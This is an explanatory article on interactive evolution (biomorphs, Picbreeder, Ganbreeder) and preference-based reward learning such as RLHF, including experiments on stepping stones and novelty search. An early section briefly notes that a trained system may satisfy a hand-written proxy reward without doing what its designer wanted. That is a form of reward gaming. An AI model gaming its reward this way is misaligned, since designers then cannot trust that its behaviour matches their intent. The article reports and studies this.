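# Learning what counts as good from human choices: interactive breeding and preference-based reward learning

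## How can choices stand in for a written goal?

Interactive evolution and preference-based reward learning are two ways to make a computer produce good results when nobody has written down what counts as good. Both rely instead on people looking at examples and picking the better ones. In interactive evolution, a person breeds images, tunes or designs by choosing which ones will be the parents of the next batch. Preference-based reward learning fits a scoring function to people's choices between examples, then trains a system to score well on it. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

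The same three terms describe both methods. The *chooser* is the person (or, in some later work, the AI model) who picks between candidates. A *candidate* is one of the items on offer, such as an image, a design, a clip of behaviour or a text. The *generator* is the process that produces the candidates, so it limits what the chooser can pick.

### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write

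Automatic search usually needs a number to optimize. An evolutionary algorithm ranks a population of designs with a fitness function, then copies and alters the best ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, uses a reward function to score what happened. Somebody has to write these functions first, which is easy for chess, because the rules already define who won, but hard for pictures. In *Picbreeder*, Secretan, Beato and colleagues (2011) point out that it is difficult for ordinary evolutionary algorithms to determine whether an image is attractive, although people can tell without effort.

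Physical tasks raise the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Its reward must be a function of its sensor readings, and it is not clear which readings indicate a scrambled egg. A designer can write a simpler rule that roughly tracks the task, but the robot may then satisfy the rule without doing what the designer wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes that a reward for final success alone may come too rarely for the system to learn from it. Designers therefore add rewards for things that usually accompany success, and the system may pursue those things for their own sake.

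The best-known example is a backflip, which OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot was Hopper, a simulated machine with one leg. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function by hand. It rewards backward rotation, and gives a larger reward when the robot is high off the ground, when its joints are working hard and when it is moving backwards. It has no term for landing or for how the flip looks. The robot learned to flip with this function, but the researchers found the result much less elegant than the backflip it learned from a person's choices.

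People can sometimes show the robot what to do instead. Inverse reinforcement learning, for instance, infers a reward function from demonstrations. But Christiano and colleagues note that people cannot easily demonstrate behaviour for a body very unlike their own. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system trained on demonstrations struggles to outperform its demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would prefer from a machine. People can compare two clips of a backflip without being able to do one themselves.

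### Methodical and unconscious selection

Breeders relied on choice long before programmers did. In the first chapter of *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin distinguished two ways their choices change animals and plants.

In methodical selection, the breeder picks parents to meet a definite aim, such as a new strain better than any in the country. Sir John Sebright used to say of pigeons that he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for the head and beak. In Saxony, men selected merino sheep as a trade. They put each sheep on a table and examined it three times, months apart, before choosing which to breed from.

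Unconscious selection changes a breed without the breeder intending it. A man who keeps pointers wants good dogs, so he buys the best he can and breeds from the best of his own. Over the centuries, this alters the breed. Darwin's clearest case is two flocks of Leicester sheep, owned by a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess. Both men had bred purely from the same original stock for more than fifty years, and nobody who knew the subject suspected either of bringing in other stock. Yet the flocks had come to look like two different varieties, which neither owner had expected or wanted.

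Darwin thought that the fantail pigeon had a similar origin. Whoever first kept a bird with a slightly larger tail had no idea what its descendants would become, and no one would have tried to make a fantail before seeing a pigeon whose tail was already a little unusual. Nature is the generator in the terms introduced above, and the breeder has to wait for it to supply small variations before accumulating them.

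Choices can therefore replace a written goal in two situations. In one, the chooser has a goal but cannot put it into words, like the evaluator who recognizes a good backflip on sight. In the other, the chooser has no distant goal and simply keeps preferring one animal to another, as Buckley did for fifty years. Trying to infer what the chooser wants from the choices makes more sense in the first situation. In the second, it is less clear what there is to infer, since Buckley never aimed for the sheep he ended up with.

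### Biomorphs

The biologist Richard Dawkins turned this kind of breeding into a computer program for *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), his book on natural selection for general readers. An earlier program in the same book had a written goal. It began with a random string of letters, made copies with occasional errors and kept whichever copy was closest to a short line from *Hamlet*. Its first run reached the line in 43 generations. Dawkins thought this program was misleading, because evolution has no distant target. In his next program, he removed the target and let a person select.

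That program draws *biomorphs*, which are symmetrical line figures. Nine whole numbers, the "genes", control how a branching tree grows. One gene may affect the angle of the branches, another their length, and another how many times they divide. A child inherits its parent's nine numbers, with one raised or lowered by one. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that the parent stood in the middle of the screen with its offspring around it. The user clicked on one of the offspring, which glided to the centre and had offspring of its own. Dawkins remembered eight offspring, but an editor corrected this to fourteen, and Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, describes a choice among nine drawings.

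The program contains no fitness function. The drawings come to reflect the user's taste because the user keeps choosing among them. Bullock contrasts this with the ordinary idea of artistic creation, in which the artist both makes changes and judges whether they are improvements. Here the computer makes random changes and the person only judges them.

Dawkins had expected only various kinds of trees, but the line of descent printed in his book runs from a single dot to an eight-legged, insect-like figure in 29 generations. Once he noticed a resemblance to an insect, he began to pick whichever child looked most like one, so his choices went from something close to unconscious selection to methodical selection.

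He then lost his insects because the program could not save their genes. He still had pictures of them and of all their ancestors back to the dot, but he found it tedious and difficult to breed them again. He would have recognized the insect at once if it had appeared, but this did not help him choose among several shapeless children twenty generations earlier.

What a user could breed also depended heavily on the generator. Dawkins later increased the number of genes from nine to sixteen, adding body segments like those of a centipede and new kinds of symmetry. He recalls that this dramatically widened the range of forms he could breed, and that the symmetry genes soon gave him flowers and butterflies. Even with a fixed set of genes, random mutation in the biomorphs strongly favours simple shapes, according to *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*. A user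 who seems to like simple figures may just have seen more of them.

It is hard to say whether Dawkins's Biomorphs was the first program of its kind. Bullock calls it the first commercially released artificial-life software and credits it with inspiring a body of evolutionary art. Secretan and colleagues describe many later programs for breeding art as followers of Biomorphs.

### The breeding loop

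*Interactive evolution* is the general name for evolutionary search in which a person's choices replace a written fitness function.

1. The generator produces a batch of candidates, which at the start are usually random.
2. The chooser picks the one or several that appeal most.
3. The generator makes variants of these parents, with small random changes, and may combine the features of two parents in one child.
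4. The variants form the next batch, and the process returns to step 2 until the chooser is satisfied or gives up.

Secretan and colleagues' system, Picbreeder, is a website on which people breed images. They also list improvised jazz, three-dimensional models, industrial designs and police sketches of faces among the applications of interactive breeding. The method suits police sketches particularly well because a witness may recognise a face without being able to describe it.

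The user doesn't need to know how the generator works, or have any idea at the start of what would be worth finding. But the loop makes no progress unless a person looks at every generation and chooses.

Dawkins mentioned a way around this in 1986, which was to program the computer to record which qualities people had favoured and keep selecting for the same sort of thing. He put the idea aside because it brought him no closer to simulating natural selection, which was his subject, but it is a fair description of preference-based reward learning.

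### The reward-learning loop

Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form of this method to two groups, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2011. The name RLHF came later, and many researchers now also use it for other kinds of feedback, such as corrections and comments in ordinary language. Later work often cites the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind, as seminal.

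The system being trained is the *policy*. It may control a simulated robot, play a video game or write text, and it is the generator because its behaviour supplies the candidates. A *reward model*, which is a function learned from human judgements, gives each candidate a score. Training repeats the following steps.

1. The policy acts, and the software records its behaviour.
2. A person watches two short clips of that behaviour and indicates which is better. This judgement is a *pairwise comparison*. The person can also call the clips equally good, or decline to compare them.
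3. A learning algorithm adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the comparisons collected so far. To connect scores with choices it uses the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about how likely people are to prefer the candidate with the higher score.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its behaviour earns higher scores from the reward model. The behaviour changes, and the software draws new pairs from it.

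In the backflip case, the policy at first moved at random, so early on the evaluator had to choose which of two random movements came closer to a flip. The evaluator was in much the same position as a pigeon-fancier looking at a slightly unusual tail but, unlike the fancier, already had the finished backflip in mind.

The steps run in parallel, so the policy's training does not have to pause for the person. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write in *Learning through human feedback* that the design "separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour to achieve it". The separation is largely meant to reduce how much a person has to judge. A policy of this kind may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues considered it impractical for a person to supply the reward for all of it. With a reward model, the person judges a small sample and the model scores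 the rest.

Researchers in the two fields had some awareness of each other's work. Christiano and colleagues cite an early paper on Picbreeder as an example of optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning.

### What each loop leaves behind

Breeding leaves artefacts. If the software saves the genes, as Dawkins's did after he had lost his insects, it also leaves a family tree showing which candidate descended from which. Both can be useful to other people. On Picbreeder, a user can publish an image and a stranger can continue breeding from it. The tree shows that somebody preferred a certain image to its siblings on a certain occasion, but it doesn't contain a rule for telling good images from bad ones. Anyone who wants another image to the same person's taste has to go back to that person.

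Reward learning produces a reward model, which can score any candidate, including those nobody has looked at, even if the original choosers are no longer available. Developers can keep the model and use it to train a second policy. Kaufmann and colleagues mention two further advantages: researchers can evaluate the reward model separately from the policy, and the policy can continue training on behaviour that nobody has labelled.

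The scores are still estimates from a limited set of comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons throughout training. As a policy changes, it starts doing things that did not occur in the earlier clips, and the reward model can only extrapolate until someone judges clips of the new behavior.

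## How do Picbreeder and Ganbreeder work?

Secretan and colleagues at the University of Central Florida opened Picbreeder to the public on 1 August 2007. Ganbreeder appeared in 2018 and later became Artbreeder. Both sites let people breed from each other's pictures, but Ganbreeder draws them with a neural network trained on photographs. The generator is the main difference between the two sites, and it strongly affects what users can find.

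### A session on Picbreeder

A user can start from random images but usually begins by browsing what other people have published. The front page shows the best-rated images, the ones people have continued most often, new images with good ratings, and eight images picked at random. Pressing the Evolve button under any of them opens the breeding program with a copy of that image's genes.

The program displays 15 images. The user selects between one and 14 of them as parents and presses Evolve again. The program makes the next batch by mutation and by crossover, which combines two parents' genes. A slider sets the size of the mutations, from "Small Changes" to "Big Changes". A user who likes nothing in a batch can ask for another from the same parents, or go back to an earlier generation and choose different parents. The user can also keep the shapes fixed while breeding the colours, or the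 reverse.

A user who is satisfied with an image selects it, presses Publish and adds tags such as "face" or "fish". Other people can rate it. The server keeps every generation of the session, but visitors see only the published image.

Starting a new session from somebody else's image is called *branching*. The session uses a copy, so the original stays on the site and several people can evolve it in different directions. Each image's page links to its parent and its children, so visitors can trace the family tree.

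### How a CPPN draws an image

Picbreeder stores each image as a *compositional pattern-producing network* (CPPN), a small network of mathematical functions, rather than as a grid of pixels. To draw the image, the program feeds the network each pixel's horizontal position *x*, vertical position *y* and distance *d* from the centre of the image. The network returns three numbers, which set the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The program can draw the same network at any resolution because the network gives a colour for every point.

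Each node in the network multiplies its inputs by the weights of the connections they arrive on, adds the results together and applies a function *f* to the sum:

output = *f*(*w*₁ · input₁ + *w*₂ · input₂ + …)

In Picbreeder, *f* may be a sine, a cosine, a Gaussian (a bell curve), a sigmoid (a smooth step from low to high) or the identity, which returns the sum unchanged. These functions account for much of how the images look. A Gaussian of *x* has the same value at *x* and −*x*, so a pattern that depends on it is the same on the left and right, as a face roughly is. A sine of *x* rises and falls at regular intervals, which gives stripes. Adding a slowly changing function to the sine makes the stripes vary as they repeat, like fingers or vertebrae. A Gaussian deeper in the network can make only one part of the image symmetrical.

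CPPNs have a very large advantage over working with pixels. Almost all of the roughly 9.5 × 10^1,444,943 possible colour images of 500 by 400 pixels look like static. Images from random CPPNs have clear shapes and regular patterns, but they don't look like anything in particular. Secretan and colleagues produced their random examples by running evolution for about as many generations as real Picbreeder images had taken, with random choices in place of a person's. This suggests that the shapes and patterns come from the CPPN, and that people's choices are what lead to the faces and fish on the site.

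### How NEAT makes the networks larger

Picbreeder's networks grow as users breed them, whereas Dawkins's first biomorphs always had nine genes. Picbreeder does this with NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2002 for evolving neural networks.

NEAT starts with very small networks. Over generations, it changes their weights and adds nodes and connections, and each addition gives the image a new way to vary. Choosing the right network size at the start would be hard, because nobody knows how many nodes it takes to draw a face. A search that began with a very large network would have to adjust all of its weights at once. With NEAT, the user first finds something promising among simple images, and later additions elaborate on it. Secretan and colleagues show a line of descent in which a crude face gradually gains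 features while keeping its basic layout.

By August 2010, the network behind the average published image had about 50 nodes and 147 connections. Images with more generations behind them tended to have larger networks, with a correlation of 0.95 for nodes and 0.97 for connections.

### User fatigue

Growth of this kind takes many generations, and people tire quickly. Takagi (2001), in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, surveyed about 250 papers and put the usual maximum for a person at 10 or 20 generations. Batches must also be small. Images have to fit on a screen together, and sounds or films, which users play one at a time, must be few enough to remember.

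Takagi also gives two reasons why the task is easier than it sounds. First, people cannot tell very similar results apart, so the search only has to reach the right area, not an exact point. Second, although people rate the same image differently at different times, this inconsistency did little harm to the search in simulations that used measured levels of it.

Larger batches of candidates might help in some cases. *Aesthetic Selection and the Stochastic Basis of Art* (Dorin, 2013) notes that many programs treat more than 16 candidates as too taxing. In his own artwork *Meniscus*, a virtual pond of animated microorganisms, Dorin found that he could easily scan hundreds of miniatures because most were plainly too simple, too large or too much like the others. Larger batches give the user more to choose from in each generation, but a person still has to make the selections every time.

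Branching divides the generations needed to breed an image among many people. In one of Secretan and colleagues' examples, a user needed 40 generations to breed a landscape from a random start. Branching from an existing landscape produced a different one in 14 generations, because the shoreline, skyline and general layout were already there.

Another way around fatigue is to pay people to choose. In *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets*, Lehman and Miikkulainen paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, five cents to rate a batch of nine images. Five workers rated each batch and a run lasted ten generations, so the ratings for one run cost $2.50. Of the 620 workers on the image experiments, 419 rated only one batch and never saw the results of their choices. Evolution still produced images that other workers preferred to the starting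 ones, at least when the starting images were already fairly interesting. To find such images, Lehman and Miikkulainen had a computer search for rare combinations of features, such as symmetry and brightness. Runs that started from these images ended with better-rated images than runs that started at random.

### What Picbreeder's users bred

By 1 August 2010, Picbreeder held over 7,500 published images, produced by more than 155,000 selections. Users had branched 88.1% of the images from another image on the site. The average published image took 20.3 generations in its final session, close to Takagi's limit, but had 151.2 generations behind it in all, spread over nearly ten earlier sessions. The medians were 11 generations for the final session and 135 in total.

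Picbreeder's "top-rated" category contained 763 images with at least three ratings and an average of 3.0 or more. Only about 2% of them took 20 generations or fewer, and Secretan and colleagues conclude that a person working alone would have been unlikely to produce the rest. That is probably right, but it does not mean that more generations made the images better. The top-rated images averaged 153.9 generations, hardly more than the 151.2 for all published images. Among rated images, the correlation between generations and rating was only 0.088, and network size was almost as weak a predictor. Secretan and colleagues compare this to traditional art, where people still admire the *Mona Lisa* as much as newer work.

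The site also depended on a small number of enthusiasts. It had more than 85,000 visits, but only slightly over 500 people registered. The ten most productive users, about 2% of registered users, published over half of the top-rated images. One person published more than 2,500 images, about a third of the collection, and the researchers contributed 827. On average, an active user influenced 2.3 others through branching, but the median was zero. Picbreeder's images therefore reflect the tastes of a few devoted people more than those of the general public.

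Top-rated images had more top-rated children than images overall, with an average of 0.37 compared with 0.09. But most top-rated images did not have a top-rated parent, which is a reason to keep every published image and to show visitors some at random.

### Pooling votes

Several earlier systems also let many people breed images together, but everyone shared a single population. In *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993), a supercomputer displayed 16 abstract images on an arc of screens. Visitors stood on sensors in front of the ones they liked, and those images became the parents of the next generation. *Galápagos* (Sims, 1997), which ran in Tokyo from 1997 to 2000, let visitors do the same with animated three-dimensional forms.

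Electric Sheep, a screen-saver that shows animated fractal patterns called sheep, moved the idea onto people's own computers. All of its users share one flock, and their votes influence which sheep survive and mate (Draves, *Electric Sheep*, 2002). Users can also design sheep by hand and add them to the flock. In *The Electric Sheep Screen-Saver* (2005), Draves reported on 11 weeks of operation and concluded that the system mainly amplified its users' creativity.

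The Living Image Project, which ran on the web from September 2006 to November 2007, is the closest comparison to Picbreeder because it also used NEAT to evolve colour images. Visitors voted for their favourites, up to 25 times a day, and a new generation replaced the old one after 300 votes. In 14 months, 8,346 votes produced 25 generations, while an average Picbreeder user completed nearly that many in a single session.

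The voters also had no way to agree on what they were trying to breed, so one person's votes for something like a face could cancel another's for something like a flower. Lehman and Miikkulainen had a similar problem in preliminary tests with their paid workers. When they averaged the ratings, mediocre images won because the interesting ones divided opinion. Suppose five people give one image 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, and all give another image 3. The second has the higher average, though nobody much likes it. Lehman and Miikkulainen therefore gave each image offspring according to how many people had rated it highest in the batch, a rule under which the first image does well.

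Branching avoids the conflict between users' tastes. A user who wants a face and a user who wants a flower can start from the same image and each publish their own result. This works because Picbreeder does not need to produce one image that suits everybody. A company choosing a single chair to manufacture could let its customers breed chairs in this way, but it would still have to weigh their tastes against each other at the end.

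### Ganbreeder

Ganbreeder keeps the branching and replaces the CPPN with a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the *latent vector*, into an image. The discriminator learns to tell these images from real photographs, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the developer keeps only the generator.

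The network behind Ganbreeder was BigGAN, which Google had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. BigGAN takes two lists of numbers, the latent vector and a class vector that determines the category. The blog AI Weirdness explains that one class vector turns a patch of random noise into a flower, and another turns the same noise into a dog. Since class vectors are lists of numbers, a program can average them. The average of "saluki", a breed of dog, and "daisy" belongs to no ImageNet category, and BigGAN draws it as a kind of flower made of dog.

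In Ganbreeder, an image's genes are its latent vector and class vector. The site makes children by slightly changing the numbers in these vectors. It mixes two images by blending their vectors *a* and *b*, in the simplest case as (1 − *t*) · *a* + *t* · *b* for some *t* between 0 and 1. Every image has its own web address, so anyone with the link can continue from it. Simon says in *Ganbreeder.app* that he named the site after Picbreeder, and he calls the GAN "simply the engine" for an experiment in breeding and sharing.

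A Picbreeder image starts simple and becomes more complex as NEAT adds to its network. In Ganbreeder, the vectors never get longer and BigGAN never changes, so the first image in a line of descent can be as detailed as the last. Ganbreeder users therefore do not have to wait a hundred generations for something recognisable, and they branch to see where an image might lead.

Groskin reports in *These Stunning Images Were Created Using The Forces Behind Evolution* that thousands of people used Ganbreeder to breed millions of images. Simon then replaced it with Artbreeder, which has sliders, also called "genes", for particular features, such as facial hair and glasses in portraits. When crossing two images, the user can also set how much each parent contributes. Artbreeder keeps the images' family trees. For *Latent Lineages*, Simon printed the complete trees of individual images, some with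 thousands of steps, and exhibited them at Art Basel in 2025.

### Breeding towards a target

Earlier in 2018, Bontrager, Lin and colleagues tested in *Deep Interactive Evolution* whether people could use a trained generator to breed an image they had in mind. The researchers trained separate GANs on images of faces, shoes and chairs. Each GAN generated images from a latent vector of only 20 numbers, which kept the search space small.

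The user sees 20 images and selects any number of parents. For each child, the program usually takes two parents and copies each of the 20 numbers from one or the other at random. Half the time, it then adds random noise, and a slider sets how much. It also carries the parents over to the next batch, with the same chance of added noise, and adds two completely new images to every batch so that the user has fresh features to select.

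Sixteen volunteers practised on chairs and then tried to recreate two images, using at least ten generations for each. The first was a shoe they picked from a set the system had generated, and the second was a photograph of a face, which they chose freely. They rated their success at 3.8 out of 5 for the shoe and 2.2 for the face.

Bontrager and colleagues also showed the volunteers a shuffled set of all the images they had selected and asked them to pick the best. If breeding was working, the best image should tend to come late in the run. On average, the best face came 79% of the way through, which suggests that the faces were still improving near the end. The best shoe came at 56%. Many volunteers had found the shoe they wanted within a few generations and spent the rest of the run looking at near-copies of it.

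The shoe was an easier target than the face. It had come out of the same generator, so some latent vector was certain to produce it, which was not guaranteed for the face. People are also less particular about shoes than about faces. The study had no comparison group using CPPNs, so it cannot show how much the GAN helped, although other researchers had already found it difficult to re-create Picbreeder images on purpose by breeding.

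Over half the volunteers collected traits. They kept, for example, one image for its hair and another for the shape of its face, and waited for crossover to combine them. About a quarter picked the closest overall likeness each time. Some enjoyed the unpredictability and others found it frustrating. Volunteers often asked for a way to save the best image so far, because mutation sometimes destroyed it.

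Schrum, Gutierrez and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks*, gave users more direct control. Their program breeds levels for the video games *Super Mario Bros.* and *The Legend of Zelda*, and also lets users adjust the individual numbers in the latent vector with sliders. Of the 21 people who stated a preference, 13 preferred the sliders to breeding, and 14 of 22 got better levels when they could use both. Schrum and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small for firm conclusions. Users complained that the sliders had no clear meaning, so there was no obvious way to add more enemies.

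### What the generator puts within reach

A large enough CPPN can in principle represent any image, but a user can find only what turns up in a batch of 15, and hardly any image in a random starting batch depicts anything. Nearly every point in the space of a trained GAN produces an image that looks like something, which is a big advantage for people with limited patience. The disadvantage is that the images stay close to the training data. A GAN trained on shoes will not produce a face, however skilfully users breed its images. Even BigGAN, with its 1,000 categories, has a strong bias. AI Weirdness points out that the space of images BigGAN can draw is full of dogs because ImageNet contains so many of them. The dogs in Ganbreeder's output are therefore not good evidence that its users love dogs.

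Breeding can also give a trained generator inputs that it handles poorly. In Bontrager and colleagues' system, the GAN learned to draw from latent numbers with a variance of 1. Mutation happens half the time and adds noise with variance *s*², where *s* is the slider setting. The variance therefore grows by about *s*²/2 per generation along a line of descent, unless the user's choices bring it back down. With the slider at its maximum of 1, ten generations raise the variance from 1 to about 6, and many of the numbers are then far larger than those the GAN trained on. Bontrager and colleagues found that images developed more visual flaws the longer people bred them, and they think this mismatch is the likely cause.

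Images from a trained generator may also look right but have hidden flaws. Schrum and colleagues' GANs learned how game levels are laid out but not what makes them playable, so some levels that looked normal were impossible to finish. In others, Mario could fit through a narrow gap only by letting an enemy injure him, which makes him smaller. Users discovered these problems by playing the levels, since the pictures they chose from showed little sign of them.

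CPPNs have biases, which come from the list of functions. Lehman and Miikkulainen tested this by repeating their paid experiment with networks whose nodes were all sigmoids. Workers rated the images as less attractive than those from ordinary CPPNs. The starting images also differed, because the computer had to find them separately for each kind of network, but they too depended on the functions available. Other programs for breeding art include ready-made effects such as blurs and fractals. Secretan and colleagues left these out of Picbreeder to avoid steering users towards a particular style, and they accept that some of those programs' images may be more attractive than Picbreeder's.

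Dorin suggests that candidates also affect what choosers are able to imagine. He compares interactive evolution to the oldest known acts of aesthetic selection, such as a hominid picking up a face-shaped pebble at Makapansgat in South Africa some three million years ago. Recognising a face in a stone is much easier than inventing one, but the stone has to suggest a face. If none of the candidates suggests anything, the user sees only poor designs and doesn't know which to develop.

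This influence can be harmful when the chooser is supposed to report something rather than invent it, as with a police sketch. Bontrager and colleagues warn that the faces on the screen would probably bias a witness's memory, and that even a generator that could draw every face perfectly would need extensive testing before use.

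## Does choosing by taste find things that a stated target misses?

Picbreeder's users bred a skull in 74 generations without setting out to make one. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested whether the site's software could find the skull again when a program did the selecting with the skull as its target. It never did, and they concluded that setting a goal can stop a search from reaching it. Later experiments partly support this. Selecting for the skull did hinder that particular search, but other methods get much closer to targets of the same kind, and one copies the skull exactly.

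### Six images as targets

The six targets were greyscale images from Picbreeder, ranging from a very simple pattern to the Butterfly and the Skull. Woolley and Stanley kept the site's networks, functions and mutation code. They raised the population from 15 images to 150 and gave each target 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations.

In place of a person, a fitness function compared every candidate with the target. It used the brightness of each pixel, at 128 by 128 pixels, and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. If one of these features had the value *c* in the candidate and *t* in the target, the difference was

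*d* = 1 − e^(−5|*c* − *t*|)

The error was the average of *d* over all features, and the fitness was 1 − error². A run succeeded if an image scored above 0.75. Woolley and Stanley checked this threshold by looking at the images that passed it. They also tested the fitness function on an easier problem, giving the program the correct network structure for the simplest target so that it had only five weights to find. This worked in 19 of 20 runs, with a median of 135 generations.

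When the program had to find the structure as well, it did much worse.

| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations, as a target | Generations on Picbreeder | Average connections, as a target | Connections on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 23.4 | 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 26.4 | 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 24 | 16 |
| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 12 |
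| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 57 |

The Warp is perhaps the most surprising failure, because it took only five generations to breed on Picbreeder and its network is small.

Even the successful runs produced bloated networks, with about three to five times as many functions and connections as the originals for the two easiest targets. Woolley and Stanley argue that this happens because a search for resemblance builds an image piece by piece. Each small improvement to one part needs a little more structure, and the search never finds a simple rule that would produce the whole pattern.

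Their data allow another explanation. In the ten runs they illustrate for each target, all the final networks have between 12 and 27 functions, whether the target was Simple or the Skull, so the search settings may have influenced network size more than the target did. The illustrated Skull attempts ended with 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original, so some may have been too small to draw the Skull.

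### Stepping stones and deception

The Eye is the clearest example of what went wrong. A single user bred it in 12 generations, and the images look nothing like an eye until about the seventh. The user picked these early images because they were appealing. The one automated run that succeeded took 4,840 generations, and its intermediate images do look like the Eye.

An image that leads to a later success without resembling it is a *stepping stone*. The Skull's ancestors include images that look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A program comparing them with a skull would have given them low scores and discarded them. Researchers call this problem *deception*, which occurs when a fitness function describes the goal correctly but steers the search away from the route to it.

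In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes breeding from another user's alien face to get more alien faces. Over several generations the eyes moved down and turned into wheels, and the image became a car. If he had wanted a car from the start, he would not have chosen the alien. He concludes that "you can only find things by not looking for them".

Resemblance to the final image can sometimes guide a search. In some Picbreeder lineages, a crude face becomes a better face, and every image along the way resembles the final one. Dawkins got his insects partly by selecting for insects once he had noticed a resemblance. Other examples show that resemblance is an unreliable guide early in a search, when the basic layout of the image is still open.

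Woolley and Stanley expected critics to blame their fitness function. They argued that a better measure of resemblance would make the results worse, because it would penalise the early stepping stones even more heavily.

### The odds of finding one particular image

A more serious objection is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets after users had found them. The Skull was one of a huge number of images that users might have found and liked, but the automated search had to reach that particular one. Similarly, someone who shuffles a pack of cards and then tries to get the same order again will almost certainly fail, but this isn't evidence that the mistake was aiming for a particular order.

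The 74 generations also cover only the line that led to the Skull. At 15 images per generation, that is 1,110 images, compared with 4.5 million in each automated run. But users were breeding many other lines at the same time. Secretan and colleagues report over 140,000 generations in total, or about 2.1 million images, not counting the sessions that people abandoned. The 20 automated runs still did worse, producing no Skull from 90 million candidates, but the users produced only one, which is too few to estimate their success rate.

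Woolley and Stanley accept that the Skull appeared only once. They argue that Picbreeder's real achievement is that it regularly produces interesting images of some kind, including dolphins, apples and penguins. This is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. They would have needed to collect images from searches with and without targets and ask people which were more interesting.

They also say that a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the Skull again from scratch. This fits their view that targets are harmful, but we would expect it equally if the Skull was simply a rare find.

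Rarity is a less convincing explanation for the simplest target. That image came from a first generation on Picbreeder, yet six of the 20 runs failed to match it in 30,000 generations. When the search started with the right structure, it nearly always succeeded, so much of the difficulty must be in finding the structure and the weights together.

### Searches that keep unlike candidates

If a search fails because it throws away stepping stones, a search that keeps them should do better. *Novelty search*, which Joel Lehman and Stanley introduced, does this by ignoring the goal altogether. It rewards each candidate for behaving differently from the others. The novelty of a candidate *x* is its average distance from the *k* candidates whose behaviour is most similar:

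ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) · [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

Here *μ*₁ to *μ*ₖ are those nearest neighbours. The program also keeps an archive of past behaviours, so that repeating an old one receives a low score.

The standard test is a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends. If the fitness function rewards the robot for getting closer to the exit, the search tends to settle on robots that drive into a dead end beside the exit. Novelty search compares robots by where they finish. Once many robots have finished in the dead ends, novelty search favours those that reach other parts of the maze.

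In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) compared several methods on a hard maze, with 30 runs each. Rewarding closeness to the exit solved the maze in only four runs. Novelty search needed an average of 33,320 trials of candidate robots, and rewarding the robot for passing waypoints along the correct route needed 26,954. The waypoint reward was also a stated objective, and it did about as well as novelty search because it gave credit for the right intermediate steps.

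People working with novelty search did best, with an average of 7,481 trials. Six users, all familiar with evolutionary algorithms, looked at the paths of 12 robots at a time and picked promising ones. They could then breed from these directly, start a short novelty search from them or have the computer optimise them towards the exit. On average they made 32 choices and finished in under seven minutes. They chose novelty search 59% of the time and optimisation 12%.

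These users could see the maze and knew exactly what they wanted, and having a goal did not hurt their results. A person with a goal can still recognise that a robot far from the exit is promising, or reject one that loops back on itself. The users' advantage seems to have come from judging these intermediate steps well.

According to *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones* (2017), novelty search can become unfocused when there are many possible behaviours and spend most of its time in areas that contain nothing useful. Most new images, for example, are new kinds of blob or static.

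*Quality diversity* algorithms pursue a goal while keeping a large collection of varied candidates, each of which competes only with others of its own type. A poor match to the target can therefore survive if it is the best of its type. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of recreating images that Picbreeder's users had bred. Quality diversity matched the images far better than a search that only pursued the target. Rarity alone would not explain this, because the images were just as rare for both methods. The result supports the idea that the simpler search fails partly because it discards stepping stones. It also shows that a target can be useful if the search keeps more than just the closest matches.

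Researchers disagree about whether a search has to preserve variety deliberately. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) points out that earlier studies mostly compared quality diversity algorithms with single-objective searches, and rarely with searches that used several objectives at once. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that a search guided by objectives can solve deceptive problems without a separate mechanism for diversity.

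### Better measures and gradient descent

Later work also tested Woolley and Stanley's prediction about better measures of resemblance. Their own measure scored a poor match hardly better than a terrible one, since a difference of 0.5 between candidate and target gives a *d* of 0.92 and a difference of 1 gives 0.99.

In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney replaced pixel matching with LPIPS, which uses a trained neural network to estimate how alike two images look to people. Four of their five targets came from Picbreeder. Ordinary NEAT produced simple, blurry images with a pixel-based measure, but with LPIPS it usually found the right general shape, though without much detail. Its LPIPS score was 0.44, on a scale where higher means closer to the target.

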